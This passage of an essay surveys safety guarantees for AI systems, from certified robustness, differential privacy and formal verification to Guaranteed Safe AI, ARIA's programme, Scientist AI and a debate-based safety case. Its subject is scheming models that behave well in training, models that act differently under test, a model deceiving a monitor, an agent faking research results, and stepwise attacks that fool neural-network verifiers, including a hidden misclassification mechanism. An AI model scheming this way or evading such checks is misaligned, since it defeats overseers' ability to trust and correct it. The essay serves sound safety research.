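A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited a game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels corrected this, even though an astronomical number of strange strategies would also have fit those levels. This is good evidence that training often settles on what developers intended once the data distinguish it from the obvious alternative. But if a schemer behaves perfectly throughout training, developers get no data that distinguish it from a model with the goals they intended.

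Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count of functions or goals tells us very little, but they have not justified their 0.1% estimate for scheming. A bad argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is absent. To support such a low figure, they need a theory of which functions training tends to produce, and they offer only parts of one. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. That may be correct, but it extends a general tendency to a case that nobody had tested, which is how the failed rules of thumb arose. Carlsmith's 25% estimate rests on no better theory. *Counting arguments in ai safety* argues that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it is from how developers actually train models, and it cautions against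 confident predictions on either side.

### The part of the argument that survives

People have often been wrong when they extended a result about deep networks beyond the conditions in which it had been proved or tested. Each such extension in a safety argument therefore needs its own evidence, whether it predicts danger or safety. This record doesn't show that guarantees in general will fail, and it gives no reason to doubt a theorem whose conditions are met. We also can't use it to calculate how much to discount a guarantee, because nobody has counted the extensions that turned out to be right.

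Such steps would be easier to spot if researchers clearly stated the limits of their theories. Simon and colleagues want their proposed theory to be explicit about what it cannot describe, and they expect it to break down in "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". That limitation is reasonable for a science of learning but serious for a safety case, since an attacker's prompt is a handcrafted special case.

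How much evidence a step needs also depends on the claim. Suppose a developer extrapolates from small models to predict that its next model will answer at least 90% of customers' questions correctly and will be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Although the method may be the same, the prediction about weapons deserves more doubt, because when models have surprised people, they have mostly been more capable than expected. It is also harder to check once the model exists. A few thousand sample questions will show whether the model reaches 90%, but tests generally cannot rule out a harmful ability.

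## Guarantees that do not depend on why networks generalize

The proof about a filter tested on 10,000 random requests holds whatever solution training found. Several other kinds of guarantee do too, because each is proved either for one finished network or for every possible network. They have sometimes failed because of rounding errors, software bugs and untrue assumptions about the conditions of use, not because of a mistaken theory of generalization.

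### Adversarial examples and certified robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. In an image, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, but the original tests showed only that particular attacks failed. Stronger attacks later broke many of these defences, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts.

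Certified robustness is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The proof covers the worst case, which generalization bounds do not, but only in a small region around one input. For images, the distance is often the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 1, an attacker can turn one black pixel white or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

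Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with such a proof:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the category that comes up most often.
3. Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of that category, and p_B an upper limit on the probability of any other. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer everywhere within the radius

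R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from finding the classifier that is easiest to attack. An attacker who moves the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the direction of the move. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, that plane is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16. The attacker has to move the image that far before half the cloud crosses the plane, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier starting with the same 99% loses its majority after a smaller move.

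The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, which can be any size. But the developer has to estimate p_A by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues set this chance at 0.1% and used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Their certified accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius, was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

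Another approach needs no sampling. Developers build a Lipschitz-bounded network, whose output provably cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. If the right category leads by a wide margin, a small change to the image can't overturn it. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to networks with a billion parameters, and its comparison includes these strong earlier results:

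| Dataset | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

The LipNeXt networks do better on nearly every measure, but AOL still has the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 49.0%, for CIFAR-10 at the largest radius, 108/255 (about 0.42). AOL therefore has no certified correct answer for about half of the images against changes of that size.

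More training data raises certified accuracy slowly. Doubling the training set adds about five percentage points on CIFAR-10, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of the field. The best defence without a certificate resists known attacks on 74% of images, though those attacks alter images in a different way from the changes covered by the certificates. Its developers trained it on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ FLOPs. Their scaling law predicts that this kind of robustness will level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs.

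Certificates also don't cover many attacks. Rotating a photograph or covering part of it with a sticker can easily change it by more than the certified radius, although a person would still recognize the subject. For text, it is hard even to define a small change, because a reworded request can mean the same thing as the original without sharing any words with it.

### When the verifier is wrong

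Instead of smoothing a classifier, a developer can run a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a particular network. Many verifiers work by tracking ranges. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier computes such ranges for every layer. If the right category's lowest possible score is above every other category's highest, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. If the ranges overlap, the verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and try again, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

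These proofs usually treat a network as a formula over exact numbers, while computers round after each step. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack on MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to settle every case exactly:

1. They took an image that MIPVerify had certified and darkened it until the network was only just robust according to the verifier.
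2. They used the verifier to find the allowed alteration that came closest to changing the network's answer.
3. They disturbed the altered image at random, by less than a millionth of the brightness range at a time, until rounding errors tipped the network into the wrong category.

They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 CIFAR-10 photographs, with five standard ways of computing the same network. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, and at least once with each way. Each success produced an adversarial example that the verifier had certified could not exist. Few ordinary images lie so close to the edge, but an attacker can choose one that does. Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than needed does not restore the guarantee, because nobody has proved how large the safety margin must be.

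An attacker who supplies the network itself can do much more. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built neurons that use such sums to detect the precision or order of the arithmetic, and connected them to a hidden mechanism that makes the network misclassify almost everything. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one of their digit classifiers was right 0.11% of the time when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

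Szász and colleagues tested ten set-ups of leading verifiers. None detected the network that responded to precision or the hardest of those that responded to the order of operations. A verifier could avoid the problem by following exactly the same operations, in the same order, as the computer that will run the network. But many computers vary the order because they divide the work among processors that finish at different times.

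Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because nobody knows the right answers to difficult problems. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, one called Marabou verified every problem in one set, but the organizers later found its results unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore built *SoundnessBench*, for which they trained 26 networks with 206 planted errors that standard attacks miss. A verifier that certifies any of these cases must be wrong. The test exposed bugs in Marabou and two other leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which one of the researchers helps to lead.

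Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that counterexamples must now respect the input limits exactly. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so in principle one program could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could get credit. α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, which awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Under this scoring, a program that is right 95% of the time would still gain points on average by answering. That may suit a competition, but a safety case can't treat a proof from such a program as certain.

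### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one example in its training data. A training method has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

P(model in S, trained on the first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(model in S, trained on the second) + δ.

The developer chooses a very small δ. Suppose ε = 1, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann's medical record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, studying the model can multiply the attacker's even odds by at most e, so the attacker can't justifiably be more than about 73% sure, whatever analysis they use.

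To achieve this, the training program caps the influence of each example on each step and adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution. The proof uses only the cap, the amount of noise, and the number and kind of steps, so it holds for every network and dataset, whatever the network learns.

The proof assumes that Ann's information is in only one example. If it appears in ten, the limit on the odds rises from e to e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. The proof also assumes that the code implements the mathematics correctly.

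In 2022 Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited an open-source implementation whose developers had claimed ε = 0.21. In this kind of audit, researchers train many models with a chosen example and many without it, then try to tell the two groups apart. If ε really is 0.21, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the models trained without the example can correctly flag at most about 1.23% of those trained with it. Tramèr and colleagues' test did far better than this limit, and they concluded that ε was at least 2.79, with about a one in ten billion chance of error. They found that a bug had made the noise too small. An attacker who started out 50% sure that an example was in the training data could become 94% sure, while the developers' figure implied a limit of 55%.

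The theorem was correct, but the program did not meet its conditions. Audits can refute a privacy claim in this way but cannot prove one, because a better test might find a violation that the auditors' test missed. Even a correct implementation protects only individual examples. A model can satisfy differential privacy and still output instructions for making a poison if they appear in enough of its training documents.

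### How many trials a small probability needs

The simplest guarantee of this type comes from counting failures. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials with no failures, a tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

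| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

For rare failures, this rule is much tighter than Hoeffding's inequality. After 10,000 clean trials it gives a limit of 0.03%, while Hoeffding's inequality at the same confidence gives about 1.2%. Still, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million clean trials, and a person or program has to judge every result correctly. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count starts again because the retrained model is a new system. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since 100 million conversations a day would then produce 100 failures a day.

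Engineers in other industries encountered this limit long ago. Aviation authorities want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so the case that an aircraft is safe has to rely on its design as well.

The trials must also be drawn from the conditions in which the system will actually be used. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, call these conditions the operational profile, which is the probability of each possible input in use. A system's failure rate is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so the same network can have different failure rates under different profiles. They argue that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees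 for safety-critical systems with learned components, partly because open environments like city streets are hard to describe.

Suppose a developer runs three million test conversations without a failure, and in 300 of them the user pretends to be a doctor. Those 300 show only that the failure rate for this trick is below about 1%. If the trick appears in 1% of real conversations, rather than the one in 10,000 seen in testing, it could cause one failure in every 10,000 conversations. That is 100 times the rate the developer thought the test had ruled out. The developer's arithmetic was correct, but it assumed that the test conversations were representative of real ones. A model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them also breaks this assumption.

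### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, hopes to estimate very small probabilities from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) sets out the programme, starting with a detector that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer searches for kinds of input that make a 1 more likely, and trains the model to reduce that probability. Both steps require an estimate of how often the detector returns 1, and random sampling is far too slow if catastrophes are rare.

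Their example shows how structure could help. Suppose somebody works out that the detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take around three million in total.

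Almost all of the improvement comes from independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the probability of a catastrophe is simply the probability of any one of them, 10⁻⁶, which is a trillion times higher. Partial correlation gives results in between:

| Chance that the other two conditions hold when the first does | Probability of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One in a trillion (independence) | 10⁻¹⁸ |
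| One in a million | 10⁻¹² |
| One in a thousand | 10⁻⁹ |
| Certain | 10⁻⁶ |

Each condition, measured separately, has a probability of one in a million in all four rows. Three million samples would contain only about three inputs on which the first condition holds, too few to tell the first three rows apart, so the evidence for independence has to come from understanding the network. This is demanding because dangerous conditions may well have a common cause. Suppose the conditions are that a model does something harmful, that it covers this up, and that a monitor misses it. A model planning to deceive the monitor could bring about all three at once.

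Neyman and colleagues do not expect people to understand these structures. They want a formal-language explanation of the network, perhaps as long as the network itself, and an algorithm that computes the estimate from that explanation. In the general case they hope only to match the accuracy of sampling, but they expect to do much better on real trained networks.

The results so far concern simple systems. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models. Searching for inputs that produce the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both worked better than plain sampling. This is encouraging for the goal but less so for relying on structure alone, because the best method still worked by finding examples. More recently, Neyman and colleagues report progress on networks with random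 parameters and on trained networks with two layers. Large language models have many more layers, and training gives them structure that nobody can yet fully describe.

If the programme succeeds, it will usually produce an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the algorithm will not come with a proof that each answer is close to the truth. The estimate will also be only as good as the detector, which a more capable model might fool. Neyman and colleagues treat that problem separately.

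### Machine-checked proofs about software

Programmers use a different method, formal verification, to establish what a program does on inputs that nobody has tried. They write a precise specification of what the program must do and prove that the program meets it, and a proof checker confirms every step. Until recently this took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, its language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

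The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see if it crashes, and turned them into specifications that cover all inputs up to a set size. The proofs cover 239 of these tests and inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

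No person could read 180 million lines, but nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely. A user can therefore rely on a proof that has passed without having a theory of why Claude is good at proofs or trusting Claude's motives.

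The user does have to trust the specification and the mathematical description of the computer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026), by a team at Google, describes about 6.5 million lines of checked proof about the code behind the messaging service Signal. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, or one for every 250 lines of proof. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) argues that proofs about machine code, which both projects use, leave less to trust than proofs about source code. A guarantee proved about source code can fail if the compiler that translates the code has a bug.

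An error in a trusted part can invalidate the whole proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, revealed a memory error. The error was in the runtime, the supporting software that programs written in the language Lean depend on, which the proof about zlib did not cover. Specifications can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI has made proofs easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

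People can usually state exactly what to prove about a parser or a compression library, such as that it never reads outside its memory. But a language model is a fairly short program that multiplies billions of trained numbers, and a proof that the program never crashes puts no limit on what the model writes. To prove that it never writes anything harmful, somebody would first have to define harm in a formal language. Verified software can still matter for AI safety, for example by making it harder for a model to break out of the computer it runs on.

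### Reliable claims about narrow properties

The smoothing radius, the privacy limit and the 3/n rule would all hold even if training produced an unexpected result, so learning theory's failed predictions give little reason to doubt them. There is more reason to doubt ARC's estimates, because they would require a correct account of what the network had learned, but they still concern a network that researchers can examine.

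These methods have also had errors, but these are easier to fix. When Tramèr and colleagues found that a privacy program added too little noise, developers could fix it by correcting the code. Developers can avoid the rounding attacks by using coarser numbers that the verifier and the network handle identically. Nobody has a comparable fix for a false belief about which solutions training tends to find.

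Each of these guarantees covers much less than people usually mean by safety. Suppose a developer trained a chatbot with differential privacy, runs it on verified software and has tested it in three million conversations without a failure. A user then words a dangerous request in a way that none of the tests included, and the chatbot answers it. No private record has leaked, the software has not crashed, and the test result still holds for conversations like those tested. A proof that the chatbot could not cause such harm would need a mathematical description of the people and things its answers could affect.

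## Guarantees that rest on a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose basing safety guarantees on a mathematical description of the part of the world an AI system acts on. They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous AI system, and they compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers developed better theory, the collapse rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

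### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense, comes with a numerical safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- The world model takes in a situation and an output from the AI, and returns what could happen next, often with probabilities.
- The safety specification takes in a course of events and returns whether it is acceptable. It can also set a limit on the probability of harm.
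- The verifier takes in the AI system, the world model and the specification. It returns a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or a proved limit on the probability that it does not. Some weaker verifiers only approach the right answer as they get more computing power.

As an invented example, take an AI that controls the pump for a water tank 100 centimetres deep and gives one command a minute.

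1. According to the world model, the water rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute when the pump is on, and does not rise when it is off.
2. The specification is that the tank never overflows.
3. A few lines of ordinary code keep the pump off whenever the water is at 97 centimetres or higher, whatever the AI commands.
4. The pump therefore runs only when the water is below 97 centimetres, and one minute of pumping cannot take it past 99. A tank that starts below 97 never overflows.

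This proof holds for any AI, however its developers trained it. But if somebody installs a stronger pump that adds 5 centimetres a minute, the water can rise from 96 to 101 centimetres and overflow, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

The tank's model gives a range of possible changes without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people the same way. The model would include everything a person might do, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe in every case.

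### Where learning comes back in

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column of the table below shows where the guarantee again depends on generalization.

| Level | World model | What has to generalize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | The AI itself |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator |
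| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested against models from science | The learned system, beyond the cases tested |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps machine-written, that experts audit in full | Any learned parts whose errors the experts miss |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Nothing about the laws, but facts about the starting situation still come from data |
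| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing |

An engineer can write the tank's model by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-written models may not be accurate enough for systems that affect human users, economies or ecosystems. A machine would then have to learn the model, and the guarantee would depend on how well a trained network predicts situations unlike its training data.

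The AI also chooses which situations arise. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans, half of them harmful, and the world model's only errors are to mistake five harmful plans for safe ones. On randomly chosen plans, the model is wrong 0.05% of the time. But if harmful shortcuts achieve more than safe plans do, the AI will pick one of those five. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger for specifications as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The danger applies equally to learned world models.

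Their main remedy is to keep many theories that fit the data, weighted by probability, so that the system can be cautious where the theories disagree. Computers usually cannot do this calculation exactly, though approximations improve with more computing power. The method also requires at least one theory to include the hazard, so Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives applies here too.

### An error rate for the world model

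Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for taking doubt about the model into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe within the model is safe in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this gives a 90.5% probability of staying safe over 100 steps but only 36.8% over 1,000, which take the water tank less than 17 hours. These are lower limits, because an error in the model does not always lead to harm. Still, guaranteeing 99% safety over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

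The formula requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could all occur in different runs, and their probabilities would add up. The lower bound on the chance that all n steps are correct is then 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, that is 90% for 100 steps and zero for 1,000, which makes the guarantee vacuous at 1,000 steps.

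A developer could try to establish ε by testing. By the 3/n rule, showing that ε is at most one in 100,000 takes 300,000 independent steps without an error. For the tank, that is about seven months of operation, which is practical as long as nobody changes the pump. To test a model of how people respond to an AI's advice, somebody would have to judge after each step whether the prediction was right, and the consequences of advice can take years to appear.

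A generalization bound on the learned model would not solve this problem, because it does not cover distribution shift. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume such shifts will occur, since using powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. In open-ended settings, ε would therefore be an expert's guess, and the final figure would depend on that guess.

### Objections to proofs about the world

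In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the design of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal errors. They proved nothing about the physical landing or a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so by that estimate perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of the risk.

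Dickson thinks the AI threats that matter most are too complex to model. A verifier might have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The verifier would also need detailed data about the body's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

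He expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with modelling. The forecast about proofs has held up well, as Claude's proofs about software libraries show. But making proofs easier to produce does not make a world model more accurate. Users also need to know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes, and people who reach a chatbot over the internet cannot check this directly.

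In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the related complaint that the proposal shifts the difficulty to showing that the developer's world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

### What the defenders answer

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This helps with the tank, because an inspector can read "at most 2 centimetres a minute" and check it by measuring the pump. It helps much less with a black-box simulator, where the only explicit assumption is that a network with a vast number of parameters is right.

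They add that the model can include uncertainty about itself. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, likewise points out that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set an acceptable probability of harm. This answers the objection that the approach promises perfection, but the developer still has to justify the probabilities.

They also reply that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read or trust. A verifier also has to cover every plan the system might follow, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

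Some proposed guarantees are much narrower than the ones Dickson attacks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each order against a list and would not need to simulate a body. Dickson notes that they also propose limiting the risk of harmful uses of a given sequence, which requires a great deal of biology.

Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by defenders of the approach, asked how anyone could produce a "sound overapproximation" of human psychology, meaning a description broad enough to include everything people might do. A description that covers every possible response to a message will include harmful responses to almost any message, so the verifier will reject nearly everything. If somebody narrows the description to make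 proofs possible, the guarantee fails when a person does something outside it.

Another commenter on the same post argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if its developers really had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model of the world is right, and a monitor can check for signs that it isn't. If the water jumps from 80 to 85 centimetres in one minute, a monitor can cut the power before the tank overflows. Monitoring helps less when the first sign that the model is wrong is the harm.

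### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. By April 2025, nine research teams had funding to work on such guarantees (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

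Within months, ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. ARIA moved £18 million to tools for modelling and verification.

ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the existing projects continue. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. So a programme to provide guarantees about AI had to change course because its forecast of AI capabilities was too low.

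Cybersecurity now comes first, and ARIA is giving £22 million to eight projects with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

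Ammann's May 2026 account of the programme sets out plans and open questions but reports no measured safety results. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Researchers on one of its older projects have interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes, but ARIA gives no error rates for these models. Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness for subjects such as climate and epidemics, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still forecast the wrong number of cases.

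### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also worked on Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, is trying to build a trustworthy learned model of the world at the non-profit LawZero, in a design called Scientist AI. The overview *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as high intelligence with limited goals and limited means of acting. Fortune (2026) quotes Bengio as "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible.

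Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument for its safety. The system would work as follows:

1. Software relabels the training text so that a blogger's claim enters the data as "the blogger wrote this" and not as a fact.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable any statement is, given those data. Training never rewards it for what its answers bring about.
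3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer.

The guardrail uses the predictor as its world model, so a predictor that underestimates harm is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share in any band. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

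The proof is short, but the result is useful only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users for the harm to occur. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

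They present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, the share of dangerous predictors could be vastly larger. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, might cause all 10,000 errors, in which case up to 1% of predictors could be dangerous. Their case for safety is a counting argument, and like the counting arguments for danger, it needs evidence about which solutions training reaches. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous predictors within a band. Such a search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.

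The theorem also measures danger by the best estimate the data support, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor can miss it. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. They have turned the question of generalization into one about how closely training approaches that best estimate, but their proof does not show that the estimate is accurate.

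They must also assume that acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk. If each answer raises the odds of harm by 1% and the increases compound, 1,000 answers multiply the odds by about 21,000, which turns a risk of one in a million into about 2%.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents built on top of the predictor.

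### Where the model is good enough today

A world model can support a guarantee when people can restrict the situations that arise and check whether the model still fits. The main proposed uses differ widely in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Use | What the model has to describe | Good enough today? |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | The processor and every input an attacker could send | Yes, for precisely stated properties |
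| Aircraft controllers and industrial machines | Physical motion within known limits | Often, if monitors check the limits |
| Screening DNA orders | Known dangerous sequences | Yes for a fixed list, no for new pathogens |
| Self-driving cars | Roads, weather and other road users | Only in restricted conditions |
| Power grids and supply chains | Equipment, demand and human decisions | Partly, since demand and decisions remain estimates |
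| Chatbots and agents that work among people | What people believe and do in response | No |

For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a monitor that checks whether conditions still match the world model, and a backup system that follows a smaller set of safety rules when they do not. The design is sensible, but the backup also needs a world model, and the monitor must detect the change in time.

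One system can fall under several rows of the table. A developer might prove that an AI agent can send data out of its container only through one monitored channel. The proof would not cover what the agent's messages might persuade someone to do.

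## Safety cases that rest on a theory of training

Nobody can describe the people around an AI agent well enough to prove that it will not harm them. A developer could instead try to prove that the agent's training process produces honest models. Such a proof is called an asymptotic guarantee if it shows that the process achieves the desired property given enough data, computing power and model capacity. The UK AI Security Institute pursues these guarantees because it thinks tests on current models may be too weak as evidence and full formal verification may be too hard.

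The institute's worked example is a hypothetical safety case from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe it as the first to use theory about training as its central evidence, where earlier sketches used test results. The system is an agent, slightly more capable than people, that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, does work that would take a person a week or two, and sends back a paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

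### Training by debate

People cannot reliably reward good work if they cannot judge it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy called debate. One AI answers a question, another attacks the answer, and training rewards whichever one a judge declares the winner.

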